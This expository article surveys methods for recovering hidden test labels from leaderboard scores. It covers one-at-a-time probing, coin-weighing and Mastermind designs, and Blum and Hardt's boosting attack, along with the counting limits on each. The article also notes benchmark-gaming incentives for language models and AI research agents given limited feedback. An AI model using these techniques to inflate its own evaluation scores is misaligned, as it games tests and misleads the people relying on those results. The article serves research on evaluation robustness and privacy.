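# Recovering hidden labels from evaluation scores: query strategies and their limits

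## Scores, hidden labels and what counts as recovering them

Recovering hidden labels from evaluation scores means working out the correct answers to a test using only the marks given to a series of submissions. Suppose a website holds the answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions and marks any answer sheet that a visitor uploads. The visitor uploads a sheet, changes one answer and uploads it again. The mark rises by 1/4,000 if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the visitor can find all the answers in about 4,000 uploads, without reading the questions or having any skill at the task.

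Someone who chooses the answer sheets better can recover the key with far fewer uploads, and a host can make this harder by rounding the score, adding noise to it or reporting it less often. How far each side can get is a mathematical question, and it matters in practice because hidden answer keys are used to decide prizes and rankings, and in some datasets the labels are private facts about people.

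### The exchange

The test organizer holds n examples, each with a correct label from one of c classes, and keeps the labels hidden. A participant submits a prediction for every example. A scoring interface, which many papers call an oracle, compares the predictions with the hidden labels and returns one number, the score. A query is one submission and its score.

Machine learning competitions are the standard case. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the usual arrangement at Kaggle, a company that hosts them. The host publishes a training set with its labels and a test set without them, and participants repeatedly upload lists of labels for the test set to improve their scores. A submission doesn't show how its labels were chosen, so the host cannot easily tell a trained model's output from a list composed to extract information. Asking for the model instead of the list gives limited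 protection, because *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build an attack into an ordinary-looking neural network.

Kaggle also divides its test sets into a public part, which produces the scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Public scores do not depend on the private labels, so an attacker can reach the top of the public leaderboard without learning any of them. According to *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a section of Packt's handbook for Kaggle competitors, Kaggle normally releases all the test inputs together without marking which are public. In some newer contests, it shows only a few sample inputs and substitutes the real ones when a participant submits.

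Benchmark maintainers run a similar exchange with no closing date. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) note that developers use a benchmark for years and design later models using earlier results, and that the commercial stakes of language-model rankings now give them a reason to game it.

The remaining group holds sensitive data. Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy*, point to an open-source auditing tool that measures how much a trained model leaks about its training data. For each record, an auditor guesses whether the developers trained the model on it, and the tool scores the guesses. The hidden label is whether the record was in the training set, so anyone who recovers the labels learns whose records the developers used.

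### What the attacker knows

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) assumes the least about what the attacker knows. The attacker knows the scoring formula, the number of examples n, and that the interface scores all n of them. If the interface adds noise, the attacker also knows a bound τ on how far a reported score may be from the true one. The attacker never sees the inputs and identifies each example only by its position in the list.

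Other attacks need more information about the test set. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes attacks that treat each example separately, and so can run without the test inputs, from attacks that must know which examples the test contains. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) presents one attack that requires the exact number of positive and negative examples and another that does not.

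Most real attackers also start with a decent model. On ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, standard models were right about 75 percent of the time when Feldman and colleagues wrote. An attacker can concentrate on the images such a model is least confident about, and consider only the few classes the model ranks highest for each. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest treating n as the number of examples that remain hard, and c as the number of labels still plausible for each. If two candidates remain per image and one of them is correct, the thousand-class problem becomes a binary one.

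### Accuracy and log-loss

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match. If gᵢ is the submitted label for example i and yᵢ the hidden one,

accuracy = (1/n) · (number of examples i with gᵢ = yᵢ).

It moves in steps of 1/n and so has n + 1 possible values, from 0 to 1.

For log-loss, also known as cross-entropy, the participant submits probabilities instead of labels: for each example, one number per class, adding up to 1. Write pᵢ(yᵢ) for the probability that the submission gives to the correct class of example i. Then

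log-loss = −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ(yᵢ).

With two classes and a submitted probability uᵢ for class 1, an example contributes −ln uᵢ if its label is 1 and −ln(1 − uᵢ) if its label is 0, before the division by n. Lower scores are better, and a perfect submission scores 0. A probability of zero on the correct class would make the loss infinite, so many interfaces clip submitted probabilities, replacing those very near 0 or 1 with a fixed limit.

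Log-loss and accuracy both average one term per example, so the effect of a single label is easy to isolate. AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive example ranks above a randomly drawn negative one, is harder to break down because it compares pairs. A single log-loss value can reveal much more about the labels than a single accuracy value. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives a case with two examples and three classes. The participant assigns classes 1 and 2 probabilities of e⁻² and e⁻¹ for the first example, and e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴ for the second, with the remainder going to class 3. If the interface returns a loss of 3, the first example must belong to class 1 and the second to class 2, because (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and no other labeling gives that value. All nine possible labelings give different losses, from about 0.36 to 5, so any reply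 would identify both labels. Accuracy on the same two examples can only be 0, ½ or 1.

Blum and Hardt showed in 2015 that a participant can submit lists of random labels, combine the better-scoring ones by vote, and get a list that beats chance on the scored examples. Whitehill published an attack on AUC the same year and one on log-loss in 2017, which he demonstrated on a live Kaggle contest; later papers cite the log-loss work under the year 2018. He found suitable probabilities by computer search. In 2020 Aggarwal and colleagues, then at Amazon, replaced the search with constructions from number theory that used a single query with unlimited precision. In 2021 they extended the approach to noisy scores, limited precision and a wider family of losses. Some of the mathematics is much older. Feldman and colleagues point out that, for two classes, recovering labels from accuracy is the coin-weighing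 problem, which combinatorialists have studied since 1960.

### Adaptive and non-adaptive queries

A query is adaptive if the attacker chooses it based on earlier scores. In Blum and Hardt's formal version, each submission is a function of all previous submissions and replies. The one-answer-at-a-time method from the opening is not adaptive, since the visitor could write all 4,000 sheets before uploading the first. It becomes adaptive if the visitor keeps every correction and builds the next sheet on it, which also raises the mark.

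Feldman and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive when none of its probing queries depends on an earlier score. The attacker's final list does depend on the scores, so submitting it is still an adaptive query. Queries can also be partly adaptive, and *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) measures the degree in rounds. Non-adaptive queries form one round, while k fully adaptive queries form k rounds.

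The distinction matters because the usual statistical guarantee for test scores assumes that submissions were chosen without looking at earlier results. For k such submissions scored on n test examples, the worst gap between test accuracy and accuracy on fresh examples is of order √(log k / n). With adaptive choice, the gap can reach order √(k/n). For n = 4,000 and k = 1,000, ignoring constants, these gaps are about 0.04 and 0.5.

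### Exact recovery, partial recovery and honest overfitting

Exact recovery means learning every hidden label with certainty. In their 2021 paper on noisy losses, Aggarwal and colleagues require a method that returns the right labels whatever they are and however the noise falls within its bound. They contrast this with "blatant non-privacy", an older standard from database research under which an attacker succeeds by reconstructing a good fraction of the data.

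Partial recovery means producing guesses that match the hidden labels more often than prior knowledge allows. If nine patients in ten test negative, guessing "negative" for everyone is 90 percent accurate but recovers nothing. Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, measure this improvement over prior knowledge as "reconstruction advantage". They compare an attacker who sees the inputs and a privacy-protected release of the labels with one who sees only the inputs and may know how inputs and labels are related. The advantage is the first attacker's success minus the second's. Their releases are noisy or aggregated labels, but the same measure can be applied when the attacker sees a score instead. For an attacker with no prior knowledge, the baseline accuracy is 1/c, where c is the number of possible labels.

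Attacks can recover labels partially in different ways. Whitehill's attack with known class counts makes a few labels certain and leaves the rest uncertain, while Blum and Hardt's voting attack slightly improves the odds of guessing each scored label correctly but makes none certain. Even a small gain can affect a competition's ranking, since Whitehill notes that 0.0003 in AUC separated first place from second in the 2015 KDD Cup.

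Honest participants can inflate their scores too. Someone who tries two hundred models and keeps the one with the best test score has chosen it partly because it happens to suit those particular examples. Like an attack, this overfitting to the test set uses information that scores reveal about the labels, but the participant is not trying to learn any label and usually could not name one. In practice it has been fairly mild. Allouah and Duchi cite replications with fresh test data that largely preserved the relative progress of models, and an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. Results about deliberate attacks describe what a score can reveal in the worst case, not how inflated an ordinary leaderboard is.

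### The counting limit

However clever the queries, arithmetic puts a floor under their number. With c classes, n labels can form cⁿ different keys, so the labels hold up to n·log₂(c) bits, a bit being the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They hold fewer if the attacker can rule some keys out or knows that some are likelier. A score with A possible values yields at most log₂(A) bits. Exact recovery of an arbitrary key therefore needs

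k ≥ n·log₂(c) / log₂(A)

queries. Adaptive choice does not get around this. For an attacker who follows a fixed rule, the scores so far determine the next query, so k queries can unfold in at most Aᵏ ways. Each way ends in one final answer, and fewer than cⁿ endings cannot cover cⁿ keys.

Suppose an attacker wants to recover 4,000 binary labels and each query returns the exact accuracy. The labels hold 4,000 bits. Accuracy has 4,001 possible values, so each query yields at most 11.97 bits. Dividing 4,000 by 11.97 gives a little over 334, so the attacker needs at least 335 queries to be sure of recovering them all. That is about a twelfth of what the one-at-a-time method uses, and it would take 67 days at five queries a day, the limit in the contest that Whitehill attacked. If all possible labelings are equally likely, an attacker with 334 queries has at most a one in ten chance of recovering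 every label, and with 333 queries the chance is at most about one in 40,000. For ImageNet's 50,000 labels and 1,000 classes, the same calculation gives a minimum of roughly 32,000 queries.

The floor is not always achievable. With two examples and three classes, there are nine possible keys and accuracy has three possible values, so the formula gives a floor of two queries. In the worst case, two queries are not enough. For any first guess, four of the nine keys produce a score of 0, and a second score with only three possible values cannot distinguish between four keys.

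Log-loss can have as many possible values as there are possible answer keys, in which case the minimum is a single query. But the number of digits in each reply limits the attacker. Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) roughly estimate that φ significant digits distinguish 10^φ scores. Fifteen digits carry just under 50 bits, so recovering 4,000 binary labels would still take at least 81 queries.

At the other extreme, an interface may reveal only whether a submission beat the previous best. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI research agents this kind of feedback, with at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements. These limits keep the feedback under 24 bits, compared with up to 50 bits for 50 unrestricted yes-or-no replies. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so runs with seven improvements can differ only in where the other six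 fall among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives about 14 million possible records.

Counting limits partial recovery too. Feldman and colleagues start from a fixed list of guesses, which is very unlikely to beat 1/c by much when the labels are random. An attacker with k accuracy scores has at most (n + 1)ᵏ possible score sequences to act on, so multiplying the small probability by that number bounds the chance that any strategy does well. Except with probability δ, the attacker's accuracy stays below 1/c + ε, where

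ε = 2 · max(√(t/(nc)), t/n) and t = k·ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ).

For 4,000 binary labels and ten queries, the chance of reaching 71 percent accuracy is below 5 percent. The same proof covers any interface that limits the number of bits it reveals. If the limit is b bits, b·ln 2 replaces k·ln(n + 1).

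## Recovering every label from accuracy scores

An attacker who changes one answer at a time needs 4,000 queries to recover 4,000 binary labels. A counting argument shows that no strategy can guarantee recovery in fewer than 335. Testing examples in overlapping groups reduces the total to 852, even if the attacker writes every submission in advance. The mathematics comes from the counterfeit-coin weighing puzzle and the board game Mastermind. All of this assumes that the interface reports exact accuracy.

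### Changing one prediction at a time

*On Two Problems of Information Theory* (Erdős and Rényi, 1963) gives a version of the one-at-a-time method that takes exactly n queries for two classes. The attacker first predicts positive for every example, so the accuracy multiplied by n is T, the total number of positives. The attacker then changes one prediction at a time to negative, which reveals the labels of examples 1 to n − 1. Subtracting the number of positives among them from T gives the last label.

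This method is slow because every reply after the first is one of only two values and so carries at most one bit, while an accuracy score on 4,000 examples can carry nearly twelve. The method also requires detecting a change of 1/n in accuracy, which rounding can hide.

The attack becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. The attacker first predicts class 1 for every example, then changes one example to class 2. The score rises if class 2 is right, falls if class 1 was right, and doesn't change if the label is something else. If it doesn't change, the attacker tries class 3, then class 4, and so on. With c classes, an example can take up to c − 2 changes, after which only one class remains. A test set of n examples therefore takes at most n(c − 2) + 1 queries. For ImageNet's 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, that is almost 50 million.

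### Turning accuracy into a count

Changing many predictions at once gives more informative scores. Suppose there are two classes, and the attacker predicts positive for a group S of examples and negative for all the others. The matches are the positives inside S plus the negatives outside it. There are n − |S| examples outside S, and T minus the positives in S of them are positive, so

matches = 2·(positives in S) + n − |S| − T.

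The attacker chose S, knows n, and gets T from the all-positive query. Each further accuracy query is therefore a count query, which reveals how many examples in a chosen group are positive.

Take five examples with hidden labels 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 means positive. The attacker makes four queries:

| Examples predicted positive | Matches | Positives in that group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
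| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 4 | 2 | 1 |

Examples 1 and 4 must both be positive, since their group contains two positives. The group {2, 4} contains only one positive, which is example 4, so example 2 is negative. The group {1, 2, 3} contains two positives, which must be examples 1 and 3. Examples 1, 3 and 4 are therefore all three of the positives, so example 5 is negative. Each step is forced, so no other labeling gives these four scores.

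The same four queries work for all 32 possible keys, though this is harder to see. Write y₁ to y₅ for the labels, and A, B and C for the counts in {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 4}. Then

B + C − A = (y₁ + y₄) + (y₂ + y₄) − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = 2y₄ − y₃.

The right-hand side is 0, −1, 2 or 1, and each value fits only one combination of the labels y₃ and y₄. The attacker can then compute the rest: y₁ = B − y₄, y₂ = C − y₄ and y₅ = T − A − y₄. In the example, B + C − A = 1, so y₃ and y₄ are both 1.

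Erdős and Rényi found a different set of four queries for five labels and checked it by listing the keys. They also noted that five is the smallest number of labels for which grouping saves any queries. The savings grow slowly at first. Sequence *A303735* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the fewest queries needed when the attacker fixes them all in advance: five for six labels, six for eight and seven for ten.

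### Coin weighing

Count queries are older than machine learning competitions. In 1960 H. S. Shapiro posed a puzzle about five coins, and N. J. Fine extended it to any number. Genuine coins weigh 10 grams and counterfeits 9, and a spring scale shows the exact weight of any group of coins. The problem is to find the fewest weighings needed to identify the counterfeits. The weight of a group reveals how many counterfeits it contains, so a weighing is a count query with "counterfeit" in place of "positive".

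Three weighings are enough to determine four coins. Erdős and Rényi weigh {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. An attacker can recover five labels by adding the all-positive query, because the fifth label is T minus the sum of the other four. In general, if w weighings determine n − 1 coins, then w + 1 accuracy queries determine n labels.

David Cantor and W. H. Mills found a way to build large designs out of small ones, which Martinsson and Su (2020), in *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries*, present in a compact form. It uses signed counts, meaning the positives in one group minus the positives in another, which an attacker can get from two ordinary counts. Suppose a design recovers N labels from K signed counts. To enlarge it:

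1. Take two blocks of N labels, X and Y, and K extra labels, one for each query in the old design.
2. Replace each old query with two new ones. One returns the old query's count on X, plus its count on Y, plus the extra label. The other returns the count on X minus the count on Y.
3. Add the two replies. The total is twice the count on X plus the extra label, so it is odd exactly when the extra label is positive.
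4. Remove the extra label and halve what remains to get the count on X. Subtraction then gives the count on Y, and the old design decodes both blocks.

Doubling the number of queries therefore recovers 2N + K labels instead of 2N. Starting from one query and one label, the attacker can recover three labels from two signed counts, eight from four, 20 from eight, and 6,144 from 1,024. The five-label example used the same parity trick to find y₃. However, noise in a count can change its parity and make the trick fail.

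Splitting each signed count in two doubles the number of weighings, but Cantor and Mills showed with a more careful analysis that about 2n/log₂(n) ordinary weighings are enough. Bernt Lindström reached the same figure independently. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) describes his design as one in which m weighings can handle as many coins as there are 1s in the binary forms of the numbers from 1 to m. For m = 3 the binary forms are 1, 10 and 11, which contain four 1s, so three weighings are enough for four coins. For m = 851 the total is 4,004, which is enough for 4,000 labels. Adding the all-positive query brings the number of accuracy queries to 852. At five queries a day that takes 171 days, compared with 800 for the one-at-a-time method.

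### Why fixed queries cannot reach the counting limit

The limit of 335 is based on all 4,001 possible accuracy values being equally likely, which isn't true for queries fixed in advance. If the hidden labels are random, the number of matches for any fixed list is distributed like the number of heads in 4,000 coin tosses. It is usually close to 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 32, so most possible values almost never occur.

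Kjos-Hanssen uses a standard inequality to measure the loss. A whole-number quantity with variance σ² carries on average at most

½·log₂(2πe(σ² + 1/12))

bits. Here σ² is n/4 = 1,000, which gives 7.03 bits per score instead of 11.97. Recovering 4,000 bits with fixed queries therefore takes at least 569 of them. For large n each score carries about half of log₂(n) bits, so the minimum is about 2n/log₂(n). Erdős and Rényi proved this lower bound in 1963, and the designs of Lindström and of Cantor and Mills match it to leading order. Convergence is slow, however. At n = 4,000 the formula gives 669, while the proven minimum is 569 and Lindström's design uses 852.

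Erdős and Rényi also proved that about 3.17·n/log₂(n) random lists are enough to distinguish every possible key, or roughly 1,060 lists for 4,000 labels. If the attacker accepts a small chance of failure on a randomly chosen key, about 2n/log₂(n) are enough. With far fewer random lists, the attacker can't recover the key exactly but can still combine the lists by vote to beat chance.

The argument about coin tosses does not apply to adaptive queries. An attacker who already knows something about the labels might choose the next list so that its possible scores are spread more evenly, and each reply would then carry more than half of log₂(n) bits. It is unclear whether this helps much. Martinsson (2022) reports in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* that the best known lower bound for adaptive weighing is the counting limit, n/log₂(n + 1), and the best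 known upper bound is still 2n/log₂(n), the same as for fixed designs. Martinsson calls the remaining factor of two an important open question.

### Few queries and fast decoding

Even when a set of scores determines the key, an attacker may have no practical way to find it. With random lists, the obvious decoder tries all 2ⁿ keys until one fits, which is impossible for even a few hundred labels. No known algorithm is fast for every set of queries, and one is unlikely to exist. *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (Doerr, Doerr and colleagues, 2012) reviews proofs that it is NP-hard to decide whether any key fits a given list of guesses and scores, even with two classes.

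These proofs cover arbitrary queries, but attackers choose their own. *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale* (Bshouty, 2009) gives a fixed design whose replies are easy to decode. For any whole number ν, it uses 2^ν queries to recover ν·2^(ν−1) labels. With ν = 10, 1,024 queries recover 5,120 labels.

The design assigns the labels to the nonempty subsets of a set of ν items, giving m labels to each subset of size m. The attacker collects the 2^ν counts and applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites them as a weighted sum of simple patterns, one for each subset. Bshouty chose the queries so that the largest subsets can be decoded first. The weight of each of these subsets depends only on its own labels. The first label adds 1/2 if it is positive, the second adds 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, so the binary digits of the weight are the labels. For example, a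 binary weight of 0.101 means that the first and third labels are positive and the second is not. The attacker subtracts the contribution of these labels from the total and moves on to smaller subsets. For 5,120 labels, the transform takes on the order of 10,000 steps, a trivial amount of computing.

Bshouty notes that the earlier fixed designs of Lindström and of Cantor and Mills also allow fast decoding, so the 852 queries for 4,000 labels are practical to decode. The paper's main advance concerns tests with few positives.

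Suppose only 40 of the 4,000 labels are positive. An attacker who has learned this from the all-positive query can split the examples into halves, count the positives in one half with one query, and get the other count by subtraction. The attacker then drops any group without positives and splits the rest again. After twelve rounds, every remaining group is a single example. At most 40 groups contain a positive at any stage, so the search takes about 300 queries at worst. In general, finding d positives among n examples takes about d·log₂(n/d) queries.

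Bshouty's algorithm uses the same halving but counts unions of halves, using a design that can recover larger whole numbers as well as zeros and ones. This reduces the number of queries to about 2d·log₂(n/d)/log₂(d), within a factor of two of the counting limit, and decoding stays fast. The algorithm has to be adaptive because the attacker needs the earlier counts to know which groups to split. Fixed random designs need about twice as many queries, and Bshouty knew of no fast way to decode them.

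### More than two classes: Mastermind

In the board game Mastermind, one player hides a row of four colored pegs and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the first player awards a black peg for each position with the right color and a white peg for each additional color that is present but in the wrong position. If each position is an example and each color is a class, the number of black pegs is the accuracy multiplied by the number of examples, n. Accuracy has no equivalent of the white pegs, so the relevant results are for the version with only black pegs.

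Vašek Chvátal analyzed the game for n positions and c colors in 1983. When c is well below n (at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0), he showed that there is a fixed set of

(2 + ε)·n·(1 + 2·log₂ c)/(log₂ n − log₂ c)

guesses whose scores identify every possible key, provided n is large enough. Random guesses supply such a set. This is within a constant factor of the counting limit, but the constant can be large. For a test the size of ImageNet, the formula gives about 370,000 queries if ε is negligible, compared with a counting limit of 32,000. Part of the gap is unavoidable for fixed queries. Against random labels, a guess matches about 50 of the 50,000 images, give or take 7, so a score carries less than 5 bits. The inequality used above then gives a minimum of about 102,000.

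When the number of classes c is small and fixed, about 2n·log₂(c)/log₂(n) fixed guesses are optimal for n examples. Jiang and Polyanskii, whose result Martinsson reports, extended Lindström's design and showed this. For 10,000 examples in 10 classes, the formula gives about 5,000 guesses.

Prior knowledge can matter more than the choice of query design. If a model reliably narrowed each ImageNet image to two candidate classes, the problem would be coin weighing with 50,000 coins, for which the formula 2n/log₂(n) gives about 6,400 queries.

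#### When there are about as many classes as examples

Fixed queries become inefficient as c approaches n. When c = n, a guess made without prior knowledge matches about one example on average, however large the test is. Its score gives only a few bits of information, while each label contains log₂(n) bits. Doerr and colleagues proved that any non-adaptive strategy then needs about n·log n queries, up to a constant factor. The counting limit is only about n queries, so a strategy must be adaptive to come close to it.

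Adaptive strategies for this case rely on dummy labels, labels that the attacker knows to be wrong for particular examples. A dummy adds nothing to the score, so the attacker can use dummies as the predictions for some examples and test only the rest. Finding a dummy for every example takes at most n + 1 queries. The attacker predicts class 1 for every example, then changes each prediction in turn to class 2. If the score falls, the example's label is 1, so class 2 is a dummy for it. Otherwise, class 1 is a dummy for it.

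In Doerr and colleagues' method, the attacker starts with a random guess and divides the examples into blocks small enough that most contain no match. Each block is treated as a coin whose weight is its number of matches. To weigh a set of blocks, the attacker submits the original guess in those blocks and dummy labels everywhere else. Coin-weighing methods find the blocks with no matches, and the attacker can rule out the guessed class for every example in them. Repeating this keeps halving the number of candidate classes per example. The method takes on the order of n·log log n queries, compared with n·log n for Chvátal's method.

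Martinsson and Su removed the remaining log log n factor. Their attacker first looks for n lists that each contain exactly one match, with no two lists giving the same class at the same position. A random list of unused classes has exactly one match with probability at least 1/e, so each search takes fewer than three attempts on average. The attacker then treats each list as a new class that occurs exactly once in the key, at an unknown position.

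To find that position, the attacker can submit the new class in half of the places where it might be and dummies elsewhere. The score, 0 or 1, shows which half contains the class. Asking these questions separately would take about n·log₂(n) queries. Martinsson and Su combine them with the parity trick from coin weighing and need only on the order of n queries. *Permutation Wordle* (2026) notes that this is optimal up to a constant factor even when the attacker knows from the start that no class repeats.

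The strategy uses random choices and succeeds with high probability. Martinsson later found one without randomness, which works for any number of classes and decodes efficiently. It takes on the order of

n·log(c)/log(n) + c

queries, and no strategy can do better by more than a constant factor. The final c is there because the attacker cannot tell untried classes apart for an example until one of them turns out to be right. These results don't specify the constants, so they give no query count for a test like ImageNet.

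Adaptive queries are therefore essential when c is close to n. When c is well below n, a fixed list needs at most a constant times as many queries as the best adaptive strategy, and with two classes that constant is at most about two.

### When the test inputs are unknown

None of these methods uses the content of the examples, so they work equally well when the images or text are hidden, as long as participants upload a list of labels.

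Participants may instead submit a program that the host runs on hidden inputs. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, point out that an attack can still work if the inputs arrive in a fixed order. If the program can tell that it is processing the 17th example, it can return whatever the attacker planned for row 17.

Without a fixed order, the program has to choose a label from the input alone. It can still divide the examples into groups, for instance by computing a hash, a scrambled number that depends on every detail of the input. But the attacker doesn't know how many test examples land in each group, so |S| in the counting formula is unknown. With two classes, comparing a submission that labels only one group positive with an all-negative submission gives only the number of positives in the group minus the number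 of negatives. A difference of zero could mean that the group is empty or that it has ten of each. The attacker also can't test one particular example, and the program must give identical inputs the same label.

Feldman and colleagues' attack recovered a subset of the labels exactly, but it needed the test inputs and had no efficient decoder for more than two classes. They asked whether an attacker could gain as much accuracy without either drawback. Acharya and Suresh showed that this is possible, up to constant and logarithmic factors, if all the test inputs are distinct. Their method assigns possible inputs to groups at random and, for each input and class, averages the scores of the queries that gave the input that class. Even the version with known inputs guarantees only that each targeted label is right with probability at least 3/4, so recovery is not exact.

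## Beating chance by combining random submissions

The designs in the previous section recover every label, but they take hundreds of carefully planned queries and need exact scores. An attacker who just wants a list that scores well can use Blum and Hardt's voting attack, which needs only lists of labels chosen by coin toss. Combining a few hundred of these lists can lift the score well above chance. They called the method a "boosting attack", after the machine-learning technique of combining many weak predictors into a strong one.

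### The majority attack

With two classes, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k lists, tossing a fair coin for every label in each list.
2. Keep the lists that match at least half of the hidden labels.
3. For each example, predict the label that most of the kept lists give it.

A random list matches half of the n labels on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The kept lists come from the upper half of this bell curve, which lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the middle. A kept list therefore has about 0.4·√n more matches than half. No example is likelier than any other to be among the extra matches, so each guess in a kept list is right with probability

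1/2 + 0.4/√n.

For 4,000 labels, that means about 25 extra matches per list, or a probability of 0.5063 for each guess.

Lists that score below half are just as useful. If the attacker reverses every answer in a list that is 49 percent right, it becomes 51 percent right. All k lists can then vote. On any one example the correct label leads by 0.8·k/√n votes on average, while chance moves the lead up or down by about √k votes. The lead is thus 0.8·√(k/n) standard deviations. As long as that is small, the majority is right with probability of about

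1/2 + 0.32·√(k/n).

With 400 lists and 4,000 labels, the correct label gets 202.5 votes on average and the wrong one 197.5. This lead of five votes is small next to its standard deviation of 20, so the majority is right on only about 60 percent of the examples, or 2,400 of the 4,000. Without the reversal, only about 200 lists would vote and the accuracy would be 57 percent. The gain over chance grows with the square root of the number of lists, so 1,600 lists bring the accuracy to only 69 percent.

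Blum and Hardt proved that, with probability 2/3, the attack gains at least a constant times √(k/n). The scores only need to be accurate to about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,000 labels, because the attacker uses them only to sort good lists from bad. The attacker also doesn't need to know which examples count toward the score.

The attack improves accuracy only on the labels used for scoring, which matters on a site like Kaggle, where the public score covers only part of the test set. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 random binary labels and a leaderboard that used 4,000 of them and rounded scores to five decimals. The attacker's public score kept improving as the number of submissions grew. On the other 8,000 labels, the same combined submission stayed at about 50 percent accuracy because no score depended on those labels, so the votes on them were still random.

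### Weighting the votes

The majority attack gives a list that scored 50.1 percent the same vote as one that scored 51 percent. Feldman and colleagues instead weight the votes. For two classes, a list with accuracy α gets the weight ln(α/(1 − α)). The weight is 0.040 at 51 percent accuracy, 0.020 at 50.5 percent, and −0.040 at 49 percent, where the negative sign reverses the list's votes. AdaBoost, a classic boosting algorithm, combines its predictors by the same rule.

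Weighting raises the correct label's lead from 0.8·√(k/n) to √(k/n) standard deviations. In the running example, accuracy goes from 60 to 62 percent. A plain majority needs about 57 percent more lists to do equally well.

Feldman and colleagues also proved that no other rule has a higher expected accuracy than this one when the lists are uniformly random and the attacker decides each example's label separately, using only the guesses for that example and the lists' scores. An attacker can therefore improve on it only by choosing better lists or by working out several labels together.

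### Voting compared with joint decoding

Coin-weighing designs do both. The table shows the expected accuracy on 4,000 random binary labels for four strategies. In the last column, the attacker applies Lindström's design to as many labels as the queries can determine and guesses the rest.

| Queries | One label at a time | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Exact recovery of a subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
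| 10 | 50% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 51% | 55% | 56% | 54% |
| 400 | 55% | 60% | 62% | 71% |
| 852 | 61% | 64% | 68% | 100% |

Voting is more accurate up to about 200 queries. At 400 queries, the design recovers 1,664 labels with certainty, and guessing the other 2,336 brings its accuracy to 71 percent. At 852 queries, the design recovers all 4,000 labels, while the weighted vote reaches 68 percent accuracy.

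Voting does worse because it discards most of the information in the scores. By the estimate in the previous section, the scores of 400 random lists can carry about 2,800 bits. A list that is 60 percent right removes only 3 percent of the uncertainty about each label, or roughly 115 bits in total. The rest of the information comes from the requirement that a single key fit all 400 scores at once, which voting cannot use because it decides each label separately.

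Even so, voting takes almost no computing, and it still works when scores are rounded too coarsely to give an exact count. The designs also assume that the attacker knows which examples the interface scores.

### Why more classes make the attack harder

With c classes, the attacker fills each list with labels drawn at random from all c. In the method of Feldman and colleagues, the attacker computes a product for every example and every candidate label. The factor for each list is its accuracy α if it gave the example that label, and (1 − α)/(c − 1) if it gave another. The attacker predicts the label with the largest product. This amounts to a plurality vote in which a list has no weight if its accuracy is exactly 1/c, and more weight the further its accuracy is from 1/c.

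The correct label still leads a typical rival by roughly √(k/n) standard deviations, however many classes there are. But a small lead is worth much less against many rivals. With two classes, the correct label has to beat one other total. With 1,000 classes it has to beat the highest of 999, which usually lies about three standard deviations above their average. The gain in accuracy shrinks to the order of

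√(k/n)/c.

Feldman and colleagues proved that the attack gains at least this much when k is between about c·ln(c) + ln(n) and n. For 50,000 examples and 5,200 random lists, a normal approximation gives a gain of about 13 percentage points with two classes, 6 with ten, and less than one with 1,000. In their simulations with 100,000 random labels, doubling the number of classes multiplied the queries needed for a fixed gain by about 2.3 to 2.5.

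These figures describe one attack, while the upper bound from the first section holds for every possible strategy. Up to about n/(c·ln n) queries, the largest possible gain is of order √(k·ln(n)/(nc)), so ten times as many classes require at least ten times as many queries for the same gain. Beyond that point, the bound becomes k·ln(n)/n, which doesn't depend on c. For a test the size of ImageNet, this change comes after about five queries. The bound therefore doesn't show that having 1,000 classes protects ImageNet against a clever attacker who makes thousands of queries.

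Feldman and colleagues' reconstruction attack shows that the second range is nearly correct. The attacker picks b examples, gives them random labels in every query, and always predicts class 1 for the others, so the others add the same unknown amount to every score. If b is small enough, only one labeling of the b examples fits all the scores up to a constant shift. The attacker finds it by trying all cᵇ labelings, then guesses the remaining n − b labels. With k queries, b can be of order k·ln(k/c)/ln(c), so each query recovers about one label, up to logarithmic factors.

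That search is infeasible for any realistic b. The proof also requires at least 40·c·ln(c) queries, which for 1,000 classes is about 276,000, several times the number of images in the ImageNet test set.

### Starting from a trained model

The attacker can also start the weighted vote from a trained model's predictions by multiplying each label's product by the probability that the model gives that label. The votes are then needed only to correct the model's mistakes.

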